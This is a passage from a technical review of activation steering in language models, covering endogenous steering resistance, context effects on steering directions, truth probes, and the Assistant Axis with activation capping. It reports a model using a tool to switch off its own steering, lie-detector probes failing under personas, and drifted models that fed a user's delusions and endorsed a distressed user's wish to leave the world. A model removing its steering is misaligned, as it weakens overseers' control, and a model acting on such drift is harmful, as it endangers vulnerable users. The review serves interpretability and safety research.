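D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

where m₀ is the strength at which validity is highest, and L and p control how fast it falls on either side. Preference is then (am + b) D(m) + c, and utility is a constant times D(m) plus another constant.

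A numerical example shows why every behaviour score should be reported with a measure of text quality. With m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0, preference is 4 at m = 5, 5 at m = 10 and 4 again at m = 20, while validity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. Someone who measured only preference could not distinguish moderate steering at m = 5 from steering at m = 20 that had ruined the text.

The formula has an R² above 0.95 in most settings, but a high R² is easier to reach here because the curves are smooth and the formula for preference has nine adjustable parameters across positive and negative strengths. The formula also assumes that a region of natural activations exists, and the distance from it is inferred from the fit. The curves therefore describe how utility falls better than they explain why it falls. Finlayson and colleagues also found that several layers can bring unnatural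 activations back toward the normal range, so leaving the region need not ruin the output.

Because the answers were written in advance, these measurements leave out the feedback through generated text that sustains a loop. Edits may still build up in the cache. If they do, the effective push grows while α stays the same, and a strength that is safe for the first sentence may be too high a few hundred tokens later. Once the push passes the peak of the preference curve, further growth would weaken the behaviour. Anyone who did not read the text would mistake this for fading and might steer harder.

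One could test for this by keeping α fixed and measuring utility at several points in a long steered answer. If utility fell, one could rebuild the cache from the same words without steering and measure again. A recovery would mean that the accumulated edits had caused the decline, and weaker steering later in the answer might prevent it. If utility stayed low, the words already written would be enough to explain the decline.

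## Can a model return to its task while steering continues?

In the experiments so far, continuous steering either kept its effect or ruined the text. But occasionally a model drifts onto the steered subject, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the original question, even though the steering vector is still applied at every token. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

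### Boosting an unrelated topic

McKenzie and colleagues took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation h as

h ≈ b + Σ f_k(h) d_k.

Each d_k is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and most of the coefficients f_k are zero for any one token. A coefficient and its direction together form a latent, which researchers label by the kind of text that makes the coefficient large. Adding a multiple of d_k to h strengthens the latent, and subtracting f_k(h) d_k turns it off.

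The researchers gave five models 38 "explain how" prompts, on tasks such as folding a fitted sheet or solving quadratic equations, and boosted one unrelated latent at every generated token. They excluded any latent that was among the 100 most active in normal answers to the same prompt. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because going off topic is harder to recognise when the topic is vague. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it addressed the prompt and avoided the boosted topic. For each latent, the researchers looked for the boost strength at which first attempts had an average score of 30. Few first attempts scored near 30, because most were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

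The judge counted a new attempt only when the answer explicitly started over. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while the researchers boosted a latent for body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying, then acknowledged a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a reference to Snell's law of optics.

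Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each restarted in no more than 1.2% of answers and improved in under 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. When steered with vectors built from the activations for random Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B improved in 3.6% of 278 answers, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

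Recovery was most common just below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. At the peak, 2.7% of answers contained a restart and 1.0% improved. Each strength was tested on only about 226 answers, so these rates represent about six restarts and two improvements, and the strength at which recovery peaks is uncertain. The rates are lower than in the main experiment because this test did not adjust the strength to each latent.

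### Changing the restart rate

To look for an internal cause of restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared the latents active in normal answers with those active when the same answers were paired with the wrong prompts. Switching off all 26 candidates they found during steering cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Switching off random latents with similar activity did not reduce restarts.

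These latents contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts remained when they were switched off. Only about half of the 26 latents were more active on mismatched answers. On 20 new prompts, switching off either the latents that were more active on mismatched answers or those that were less active reduced restarts, which is hard to explain if the latents simply detect off-topic text. The search used only unsteered text, so the latents may respond to something other than the steering vector.

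A prompt had a larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and improvements from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, with or without the instruction.

The researchers got a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that go astray, admit it and start again. They trained only on the part from the admission onward. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise, so it had not become better at correcting itself.

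### The same words without steering

A model that restarts its answer might be responding to the steering itself or only to the off-topic words the steering has produced. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the beginning of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% of cases after 500 characters and in 11.3% to 13.5% after longer openings. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same prompts.

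That steered rate is below the main experiment's 7.4% because the test needs long off-topic openings, which excludes answers where the model corrected itself early. The unsteered model built its cache from the words alone, so the cache held no trace of the vector. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

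In an early version of their paper, McKenzie and colleagues saw the results as evidence of dedicated circuits that check the model's consistency. In a later version, which includes this control, they conclude that the restart itself requires no internal monitor.

### Staying on topic after a correction

After a restart, the model has to keep answering the question while the vector pushes it away. The new on-topic text should help it stay on topic, just as steered text can preserve a behaviour after steering stops. McKenzie and colleagues measured this effect on 447 answers that had improved after a restart. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they had no opening text and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic opening written without steering. That opening was the same length as the text the model had originally written after correcting itself, which scored 54.5.

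On-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement over 8.7. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the correction's wording or from some internal mechanism.

But part of the difference may come from selection. All 447 answers were chosen because the correction had worked, and the 54.5 is the score for that same text. The continuations after the prepared opening were new samples, included whether or not they succeeded. Since about half of all restarts under steering fail, a random set of corrections would score lower. However, the model's own corrections follow a stretch of off-topic text, which should make them harder to sustain. A fairer test would cut each answer just after the words of correction and sample several new continuations with steering on.

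The wording of a correction may also matter more than its length. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they correct in someone else's text. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduces this gap by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), inserting a tag that gave the model's confidence as 10% raised the correction rate from 3.0% to 24.5% in Phi-4 and from 21.4% to 27.5% in a Qwen model. An admission such as "I made a mistake" could therefore influence what follows much more than an ordinary on-topic paragraph. Inserting one at random points in steered answers would show how much of the remaining improvement it explains.

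### Attractor, text or internal monitor?

An attractor does not easily explain why a model would return to its task under constant steering. In both toy systems from the first section, the state stays where a constant push has taken it. Random sampling could still bring the model back to its task if an unlikely word such as "Wait" carried the text back over the barrier between two wells.

If the original task were an attractor, most answers should return to it once steering stopped. The unsteered model's output included an explicit restart in at most 13.5% of cases. In other cases it may have returned to the task without saying so, but McKenzie and colleagues did not measure this. Even if every answer returned to the task, that would be weak evidence of an attractor, because the question remains in the context.

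Conditioning on text explains the restarts better, and similar recoveries happen without any steering. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) replaced a step in a model's reasoning with other text, such as a random Wikipedia paragraph, and let the model continue. They tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had originally solved. In most conditions the models still reached the right answer nearly every time, although irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were central to recovery, and accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a way that removed them. These models were trained in long reasoning and Llama-3.3-70B was not, so they probably recover more readily.

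Separate evidence indicates that models can detect steering internally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 identified the injected concept about 20% of the time, before it had appeared in their answers, and gave no false alarms in trials without an injection. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model could not have inferred it from its own output. A restart after a paragraph about body positions fails this test, because the model could have noticed the digression from the text it had already written.

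Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests why steering might make restarts rarer. When Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often claimed it had meant to say "bread". Steering may likewise make off-topic words look intended. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes further words about the boosted topic more likely than "Wait".

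An experiment could distinguish these explanations by stopping the steering partway through an off-topic answer and replacing the original cache with a rebuilt one, as in the tests of release. If the model restarted less often with the original cache than with the rebuilt one, traces of earlier steering would be suppressing restarts. If it restarted equally often with both, the vector's direct effect on each new token would be the more likely cause.

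Berg and Kaiser tested a different kind of resistance by giving OLMo-2-32B a tool that removes the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong steering toward negative emotion, compared with 4% to 5% under steering toward positive emotion and about 7% with random directions. It may have been responding to negative words it had already written, so the result does not show whether it detected the steering internally.

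### Recovery without a restart

The measured rates include only explicit corrections. A model could also drop the boosted topic without comment, and its layers could cancel part of the steering before it affects any words. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but they did not use its results because it gave high scores to answers that had never left the topic.

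Silent recovery can be far more common than explicit correction. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a written solution and had the model continue from there. On school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B ignored the altered step and reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases. It explicitly corrected the step in only 1.6%. How cases were divided between these two outcomes depended heavily on the judge's instructions, but the share of wrong final answers, 3.9%, did not.

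A model can recover from a single altered step much more easily than from a vector added at every token, so the 94.5% recovery rate does not apply to steering. But it does show that a model can recover often while rarely restarting, and Gemma-2-9B is one of the models that almost never restarted under steering. Scoring the relevance of each successive paragraph would show whether a model returned to its task without restarting, provided the test included only answers that had clearly gone off topic.

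### Does steering weaken with model size?

McKenzie and colleagues tested too few models to say whether size, architecture or training explains the high restart rate of Llama-3.3-70B. They also steered this model at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through the network compared with 48% to 62% in the others, which left more layers to process the steering. They chose that layer because it gave clearer results.

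Earlier evidence that larger models resist steering comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, they found that the peak effect y of steering fell with the number of parameters x, roughly as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x).

With x in billions, the formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B, so almost all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. Ali and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to three models, so the close fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape. They suggest that the extra computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector.

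The method for setting steering strength can create or hide such a trend. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows that the same raw coefficient gave a push between 12% and 27% of the activation's length in different Qwen3 models. The researchers then scaled the push to the activation and used a separate set of concepts to choose the layer and strength. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect showed no significant trend with size, though the results didn't rule out a moderate increase. Steering also worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These tests measured how steering changed word probabilities after neutral prompts, where no task competes with the vector.

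Other comparisons across model sizes give conflicting results. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two OLMo-2 models through answers of 256 tokens and scored success, coherence and variety together. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of concept and method, and the 32B model in 2. But the researchers did not scale the steering strength to each model's activations. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in Pythia models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

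*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts more robustly, which would make this an unusually hard case for steering.

Even if larger models resisted steering more, this would not explain their restarts, because McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts failed about equally badly in every model. That removes most of the difference in initial sensitivity and leaves the difference in how well models recover from off-topic text. Von Recum and colleagues found that larger reasoning models recover better from inserted text even when they are not steered, so Llama-3.3-70B's advantage may have little to do with steering.

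## Does a growing context weaken or change a steering direction?

A steering vector stays the same as the context grows, but the added text could weaken its effect even without an attractor. The text may supply more and more evidence for a different behaviour, until that evidence outweighs the vector's effect. Or it may change what the direction represents in the model, so that the same vector has a weaker effect or even the opposite one.

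### A constant push against growing evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a choice between two concepts, such as a psychopathic persona and the model's normal one. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the persona after reading a context are the log-odds before reading it plus the evidence in the context. They propose that steering shifts the starting odds and that examples in the context add evidence:

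log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the starting value without steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the amount each unit of strength adds. N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly further examples count for less. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 3 to about 95%.

To test the formula, they filled the prompt with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as the persona would answer it. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as the persona would. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only favoured one word could not explain the results. For five personas in Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out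 of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

When Bigelow and colleagues steered away from the persona, the examples opposed the push. The formula gives the number of examples needed to overcome it:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. Near N*, a few more examples or a slightly different strength can flip the model's usual answer.

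A made-up case shows why the switch looks sudden. Suppose two behaviours are equally likely without steering, steering adds 3 to the log-odds of one, and each token of context subtracts 0.05. The probability of the steered behaviour starts at 95%, falls to 50% after 60 tokens, when the context cancels the steering, and reaches 5% after 120. The log-odds fall steadily, but about half of the drop in probability comes between tokens 40 and 80. The vector still adds 3 at token 120, where the probability without it would be only 0.2%, although a graph of the behaviour would suggest that steering had worn off.

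The number of tokens needed to cancel the push depends heavily on α. If α is 0.5 and the first token still subtracts 0.05, that number is 3,600, or 14,400 for a push twice as strong.

If each token instead adds 0.05, the log-odds rise to 6 after 60 tokens and the probability of the steered behaviour reaches 99.8%. Switching off the vector then leaves log-odds of 3, so the behaviour persists. This matches how Qwen3-4B kept writing in Chinese after steering stopped.

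In a long answer, the model writes most of the text. If it updated exactly by Bayes' rule on text it had sampled under steering, the average probability of the steered behaviour would stay at 95%. In about 95% of runs, the text would increasingly confirm that behaviour, and in the rest it would confirm the default. On this account, the average effect fades only if new text comes from elsewhere, such as a user's messages or a retrieved document. Bigelow and colleagues put prewritten examples in the prompt, so they did not test this prediction.

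Their correlations are also weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. Most of the strengths they held out lay between strengths they had fitted, and they never held out context lengths. A correlation between probabilities is also insensitive to changes in log-odds when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, since a drop from 6 to 3 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 95%. A vector could therefore lose much of its effect in a long context without reducing the correlation much. The formula fails altogether at very high strengths, where the answers approach 50% whatever the context contains.

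It is also hard to say what counts as evidence in ordinary text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had unsteered models read between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens of political writing and then asked them for their positions on political issues. Longer reading generally changed more answers when the works were conservative, but when they were progressive, any changes came early.

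They then removed the 200 sentences closest in topic to each question. For Grok 4 and conservative texts, the share of changed answers stayed at 90%, from which they infer that the overall framing matters more than the relevant facts. But in the same test, the 50 closest sentences on their own also changed 90% of answers, so either part of the text may have contained enough evidence to change them. Each percentage is based on only about 30 text-question pairs.

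### When the direction itself changes

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where it does not. They began with how Gemma 3 27B represents facts. They gave it yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded the activation at the answer, and fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ is the score along this direction, the margin for a set of questions is

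margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)].

A negative margin means that false answers look more factual than true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues turned the margin negative with a very short prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. A direction for ethics flipped too. These directions may have only tracked the answer the model was expected to give, so for the later experiments the researchers fitted the factuality direction on opposite-day prompts as well.

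They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. One was about the model's consciousness, and in the other the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin turned negative for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", and stayed positive for general science questions. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The margin flipped more weakly in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and hardly changed in the 4-billion one. In Qwen3 14B they could repeat only the opposite-day test, because the model's answers about consciousness were close to chance from the start.

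Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents what fits the role it is playing. A role that includes believing in chakras would give the model no reason to change its answer on whether sound travels through a vacuum. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories, which are openly fictional, changed it much less. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin partway back. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports that truth probes often fail when a system prompt gives the model a persona with false beliefs.

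However, a direction that tracks the expected answer could produce much the same pattern. After the chakras conversation, Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. The margin thus turned negative only where the model stopped answering correctly. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the layer partly by how well the direction classified the general questions during the conversations, which may have favoured those questions. But the contrast between the two kinds of question also held in other layers.

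The steering experiment used a separate direction, fitted just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no conversation in the context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". For the consciousness questions, it pushed Gemma's answers the same way early and late in the conversation.

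Opposing evidence cannot explain the reversal, because it leaves the vector's own contribution unchanged. Relaxation does not explain it either, because a push to the right does not move the state to the left in either toy system from the first section. But the reversal occurred in only one of two conversations, in one model. The steered direction was also not the one whose margin flipped, so the experiment does not show that the reversal and the flip are connected.

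A vector can also be a problem when its effect stays the same but should change. Shih and colleagues changed the labels models had to use for their answers. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match them.

Reversals may be uncommon in everyday conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) used probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over ten turns. From the second turn on, the probes separated conversations in which the model had opposite instructions, for all four concepts in all eight models. The separation fell by about a quarter for interest and impulsivity, so some weakening is plausible even without a reversal.

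### Re-estimating the vector

If the context rotates the direction that controls a behaviour by an angle θ, the component of a fixed steering vector along the new direction is cos θ times the vector's length. This component is half the vector's length at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative, so the vector steers the behaviour the opposite way. One way to look for such a rotation is to rebuild the vector from examples placed late in the context and compare it with the original.

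In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors with and without context in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without it. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones, but never the same. Each vector comes from a single pair of activations, so part of the angle between them is probably noise.

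Comparing passages of the same length removes some of this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the final layer's vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text with the same number of words. For passages that agreed with what the model had learned, the difference ranged from 8 degrees less to 2 degrees more. The contradicting passages averaged 82 words, so content can change the measured direction well before a context becomes long.

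Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how re-estimating a direction can mislead. In a game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer is also the expected one, so a probe fitted only on those trials could track either. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe for each. On trials with rivals, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, as if some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. But a single probe fitted under another prompt scored at least 0.875 for all 14. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.08 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both scores.

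A fixed measure can miss changes too. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), the activations' projection onto a fixed subspace stayed the same size over a dialogue, but in two of three models the categories within that subspace became harder to tell apart.

A direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly. In one of Jayabahu's tests, steering with the better truth probe moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while steering with the worse probe moved it between 16% and 93%. Testing the re-estimated vector therefore requires steering with it.

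In an exploratory experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues rebuilt the steering vector for psychopathy after different numbers of examples, up to 128. A single example sharply lowered the rebuilt vector's similarity to the original. Yet when they gave all the vectors the same length, the original still steered best. A large measured rotation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original vector has stopped working.

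### Length without opposing evidence

Adding filler text to a prompt can test whether length alone weakens steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve facts hidden in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of distracting text, and steered it to put its whole reply in quotation marks. From the shortest length to the longest, the share of replies in quotation marks fell from 88.5% to 36.4% with DISCO-Q and from 89.6% to 65.8% with Comm Steer, both existing steering methods.

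The distracting text has no obvious bearing on quotation marks, so attention is a more natural explanation than opposing evidence. DISCO-Q adds its vector r to the queries, and with strength λ this changes the score of token j by

λ⟨r, k_j⟩ / √d.

Luo and colleagues found that this shifts attention from the few tokens the model needs to the many others. If one important token has 8,000 times the weight of an average filler token, it receives 89% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens but only 33% among 16,000. Their method, SKOP, removes the part of the vector that most redirects attention this way. With SKOP, compliance fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%.

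This result may not carry over to ordinary steering vectors. DISCO-Q works only by changing which tokens the model attends to, whereas a vector added to the residual stream also acts directly on each new token. Luo and colleagues did not include such a vector in the long-context test, which covered one model and one format. In *VERS*, steering in the residual stream did not fade over 50 paragraphs, although the text accumulating in the context was itself steered.

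### Separating the explanations

The difference in log-odds between a steered and an unsteered model on identical text is the most useful quantity to measure, because it isolates what the vector adds. If the context merely outweighs the vector, this difference stays constant even after the steered behaviour disappears.

Relaxation to a basin makes the effect of a constant push fade only if the pull toward the basin grows over time. Such a pull should weaken steering toward a trait and steering away from it alike. By contrast, evidence that favours one side weakens a push toward the other side and reinforces a push toward its own. For example, if each token adds −0.05, a push of −3 becomes −6 after 60 tokens.

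This comparison can fail if the filler is ordinary prose, which may count as evidence against both a very cheerful tone and a very gloomy one. The resulting shift away from either tone would look just like relaxation. Filler is neutral only if it leaves the unsteered model's log-odds unchanged, and the experimenter has to check this for each trait. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, uses filler as a control, comparing a model's answers after a real session with its answers after filler at the same positions.

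The table assumes that steering continues at the same strength throughout.

| Explanation | Longer neutral filler | Opposing content at the same length | Vector re-estimated late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence outweighs the push | No change | The behaviour becomes rarer, but the vector adds as much as before | Works no better than the original |
| The direction changes meaning | No change | The vector adds less or pushes the other way | Works better than the original |
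| Attention is diluted | The vector adds less | No change | Works no better than the original |
| A growing pull toward a basin | The vector adds less | No change | Works no better than the original |

Diluted attention and a growing pull predict the same three results, so a steering effect that fades with neutral filler does not establish a basin. One could repeat the filler test with a method like SKOP, which keeps attention on the important tokens. If the vector regains its effect, dilution is the simpler explanation.

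## Is the default assistant persona an attractor?

If a growing pull toward some basin does weaken steering, a chat model's default persona is the obvious candidate for that basin. Companies first train a model to predict all kinds of text, so it learns to continue a pirate's speech as well as a doctor's letter. In post-training, they then teach it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant, and it answers as that character unless the prompt asks for another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and tracked how far the models moved from it during conversations.

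### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model separated the answers that played the role fully from those in which the model still called itself an AI, and the researchers dropped any that did not take on the role at all. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

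Principal component analysis of these vectors gave a "persona space". In all three models, its main direction runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to analysts and consultants. The models' ordinary answers, with no character to play, lay about 3% of the way into the roles' range from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, they lay much nearer the middle.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a mean difference, much like an ordinary steering vector. If μ₀ is the mean activation over the default answers and μ_r is the vector for one of R fully played roles, the axis is

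v = μ₀ − (1/R) Σ μ_r.

The projection of an activation onto v measures how close the model is to its default character. Subtracting v at every token made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally introduced itself as Qwen, a language model, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

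The existence of the axis is not evidence of a pull, since one can compute a mean difference between any two sets of activations. Post-training apparently determines where on the axis the model starts, but it doesn't seem to have created the direction. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main direction when it processed the same answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Because the post-trained model starts at one end of the range, almost any change of character, whether to a poet or a demon, lowers its projection onto the axis.

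### Fifteen turns with four kinds of user

To test whether models stay near the default persona, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user, each in a separate set of conversations. They wrote five user profiles for each of four subjects (coding, writing, therapy-like talks and the philosophy of AI) and generated 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. In one, a student wants help with a sampling algorithm for homework. In another, a perfectionist graduate student asks why minor feedback from an adviser feels like a threat. The model under test had no system prompt.

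The models stayed near the default persona in coding conversations. They mostly did in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy and philosophy conversations, the projection ended much lower in all three models and with all three simulated users.

Real users might cause less drift than this, because Lu and colleagues told the simulated user that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, though they also told it to behave naturally. But 15 turns is short, and *ContextEcho* reports drift even in coding once sessions become long.

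Three longer case studies show where drift can lead when nobody asks the model to role-play. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was waking up. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was telling the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Qwen promised lasting companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the third, Llama came to claim a special relationship with a simulated user in distress, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The projection fell during all three conversations.

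A low projection makes harmful answers more likely but does not determine them. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with Qwen and the other models in various roles, then asked harmful questions in the second turn. The projection in the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15% to 27% of the variation. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

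### The latest message or the whole past

Lu and colleagues also concluded that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before. They converted each of some 15,000 messages into a vector that captures its meaning and used it to predict the projection of the reply. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only 10% of the variation in its change since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

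This matters for the attractor question, because a model that responds only to the latest message has no displaced state from which to return. A simple formula covers both possibilities. Let p_t be the projection at turn t, and g(m_t) the projection that message m_t would produce in a model without memory. Then

p_t = ρ p_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) g(m_t),

where ρ is the share of the old position that survives each turn. With ρ = 0 only the latest message counts. With ρ = 0.8 the model would relax as slowly as the one-well system from the first section.

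The regression cannot distinguish between these. Messages in a therapy conversation are emotional throughout, so the latest one is a good guide to the earlier ones. After a run of similar messages, p_t comes close to g(m) whatever the value of ρ. The poor prediction of changes is also expected, since we can't tell from a message alone where the model was one turn earlier. Adding the previous projection to the regression would help, and sending the same message after different histories would help more.

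The answer may differ between models. In a follow-up study, *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B when it acted as an assistant, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog), and wrote stories. They found two features that were nearly always active in stories and usually active in personas but rarely active in the assistant, which they interpret as parts of an "Immersive Simulation Mode". One of these features was active in 4.3% of assistant samples overall, but in 23% when the user expressed stress. In dialogues with emotional users, Gemma entered this mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. If the messages were equally emotional throughout, Llama's slow drift would mean that ρ is above zero.

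Danilov and colleagues also found that the assistant partly persists when a model adopts a persona. Features for the assistant's habits, such as offering help and reassurance, were active in about 82% of assistant samples and 57% of persona samples, but hardly ever in story characters. A model that plays a janitor may therefore add to its default character without leaving it, which fits poorly with the idea that the assistant and its personas occupy separate basins.

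### Putting a floor under the projection

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Despite its name, it sets a minimum. At chosen layers, it checks each activation's projection on the axis and, only if the projection is below a threshold τ, raises it to τ:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

with v scaled to length one.

In two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5, the activation h = (5, 0) has a projection of 3. This is 2 below τ, so the method adds 2v and gets (6.2, 1.6). The new projection is 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5, and the part of the activation perpendicular to v is unchanged. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, which is already above τ, so the method leaves it alone. Ordinary steering would have shifted both activations. Herbster and colleagues' selective methods for honesty and compassion use the same idea.

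After trying different layers and thresholds, Lu and colleagues settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections across a large set of default and in-character answers. Capping with these settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful character with a question. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, 65% to 89% of replies were harmful, depending on the model, so a 60% cut leaves roughly a quarter to a third of prompts with a harmful answer.

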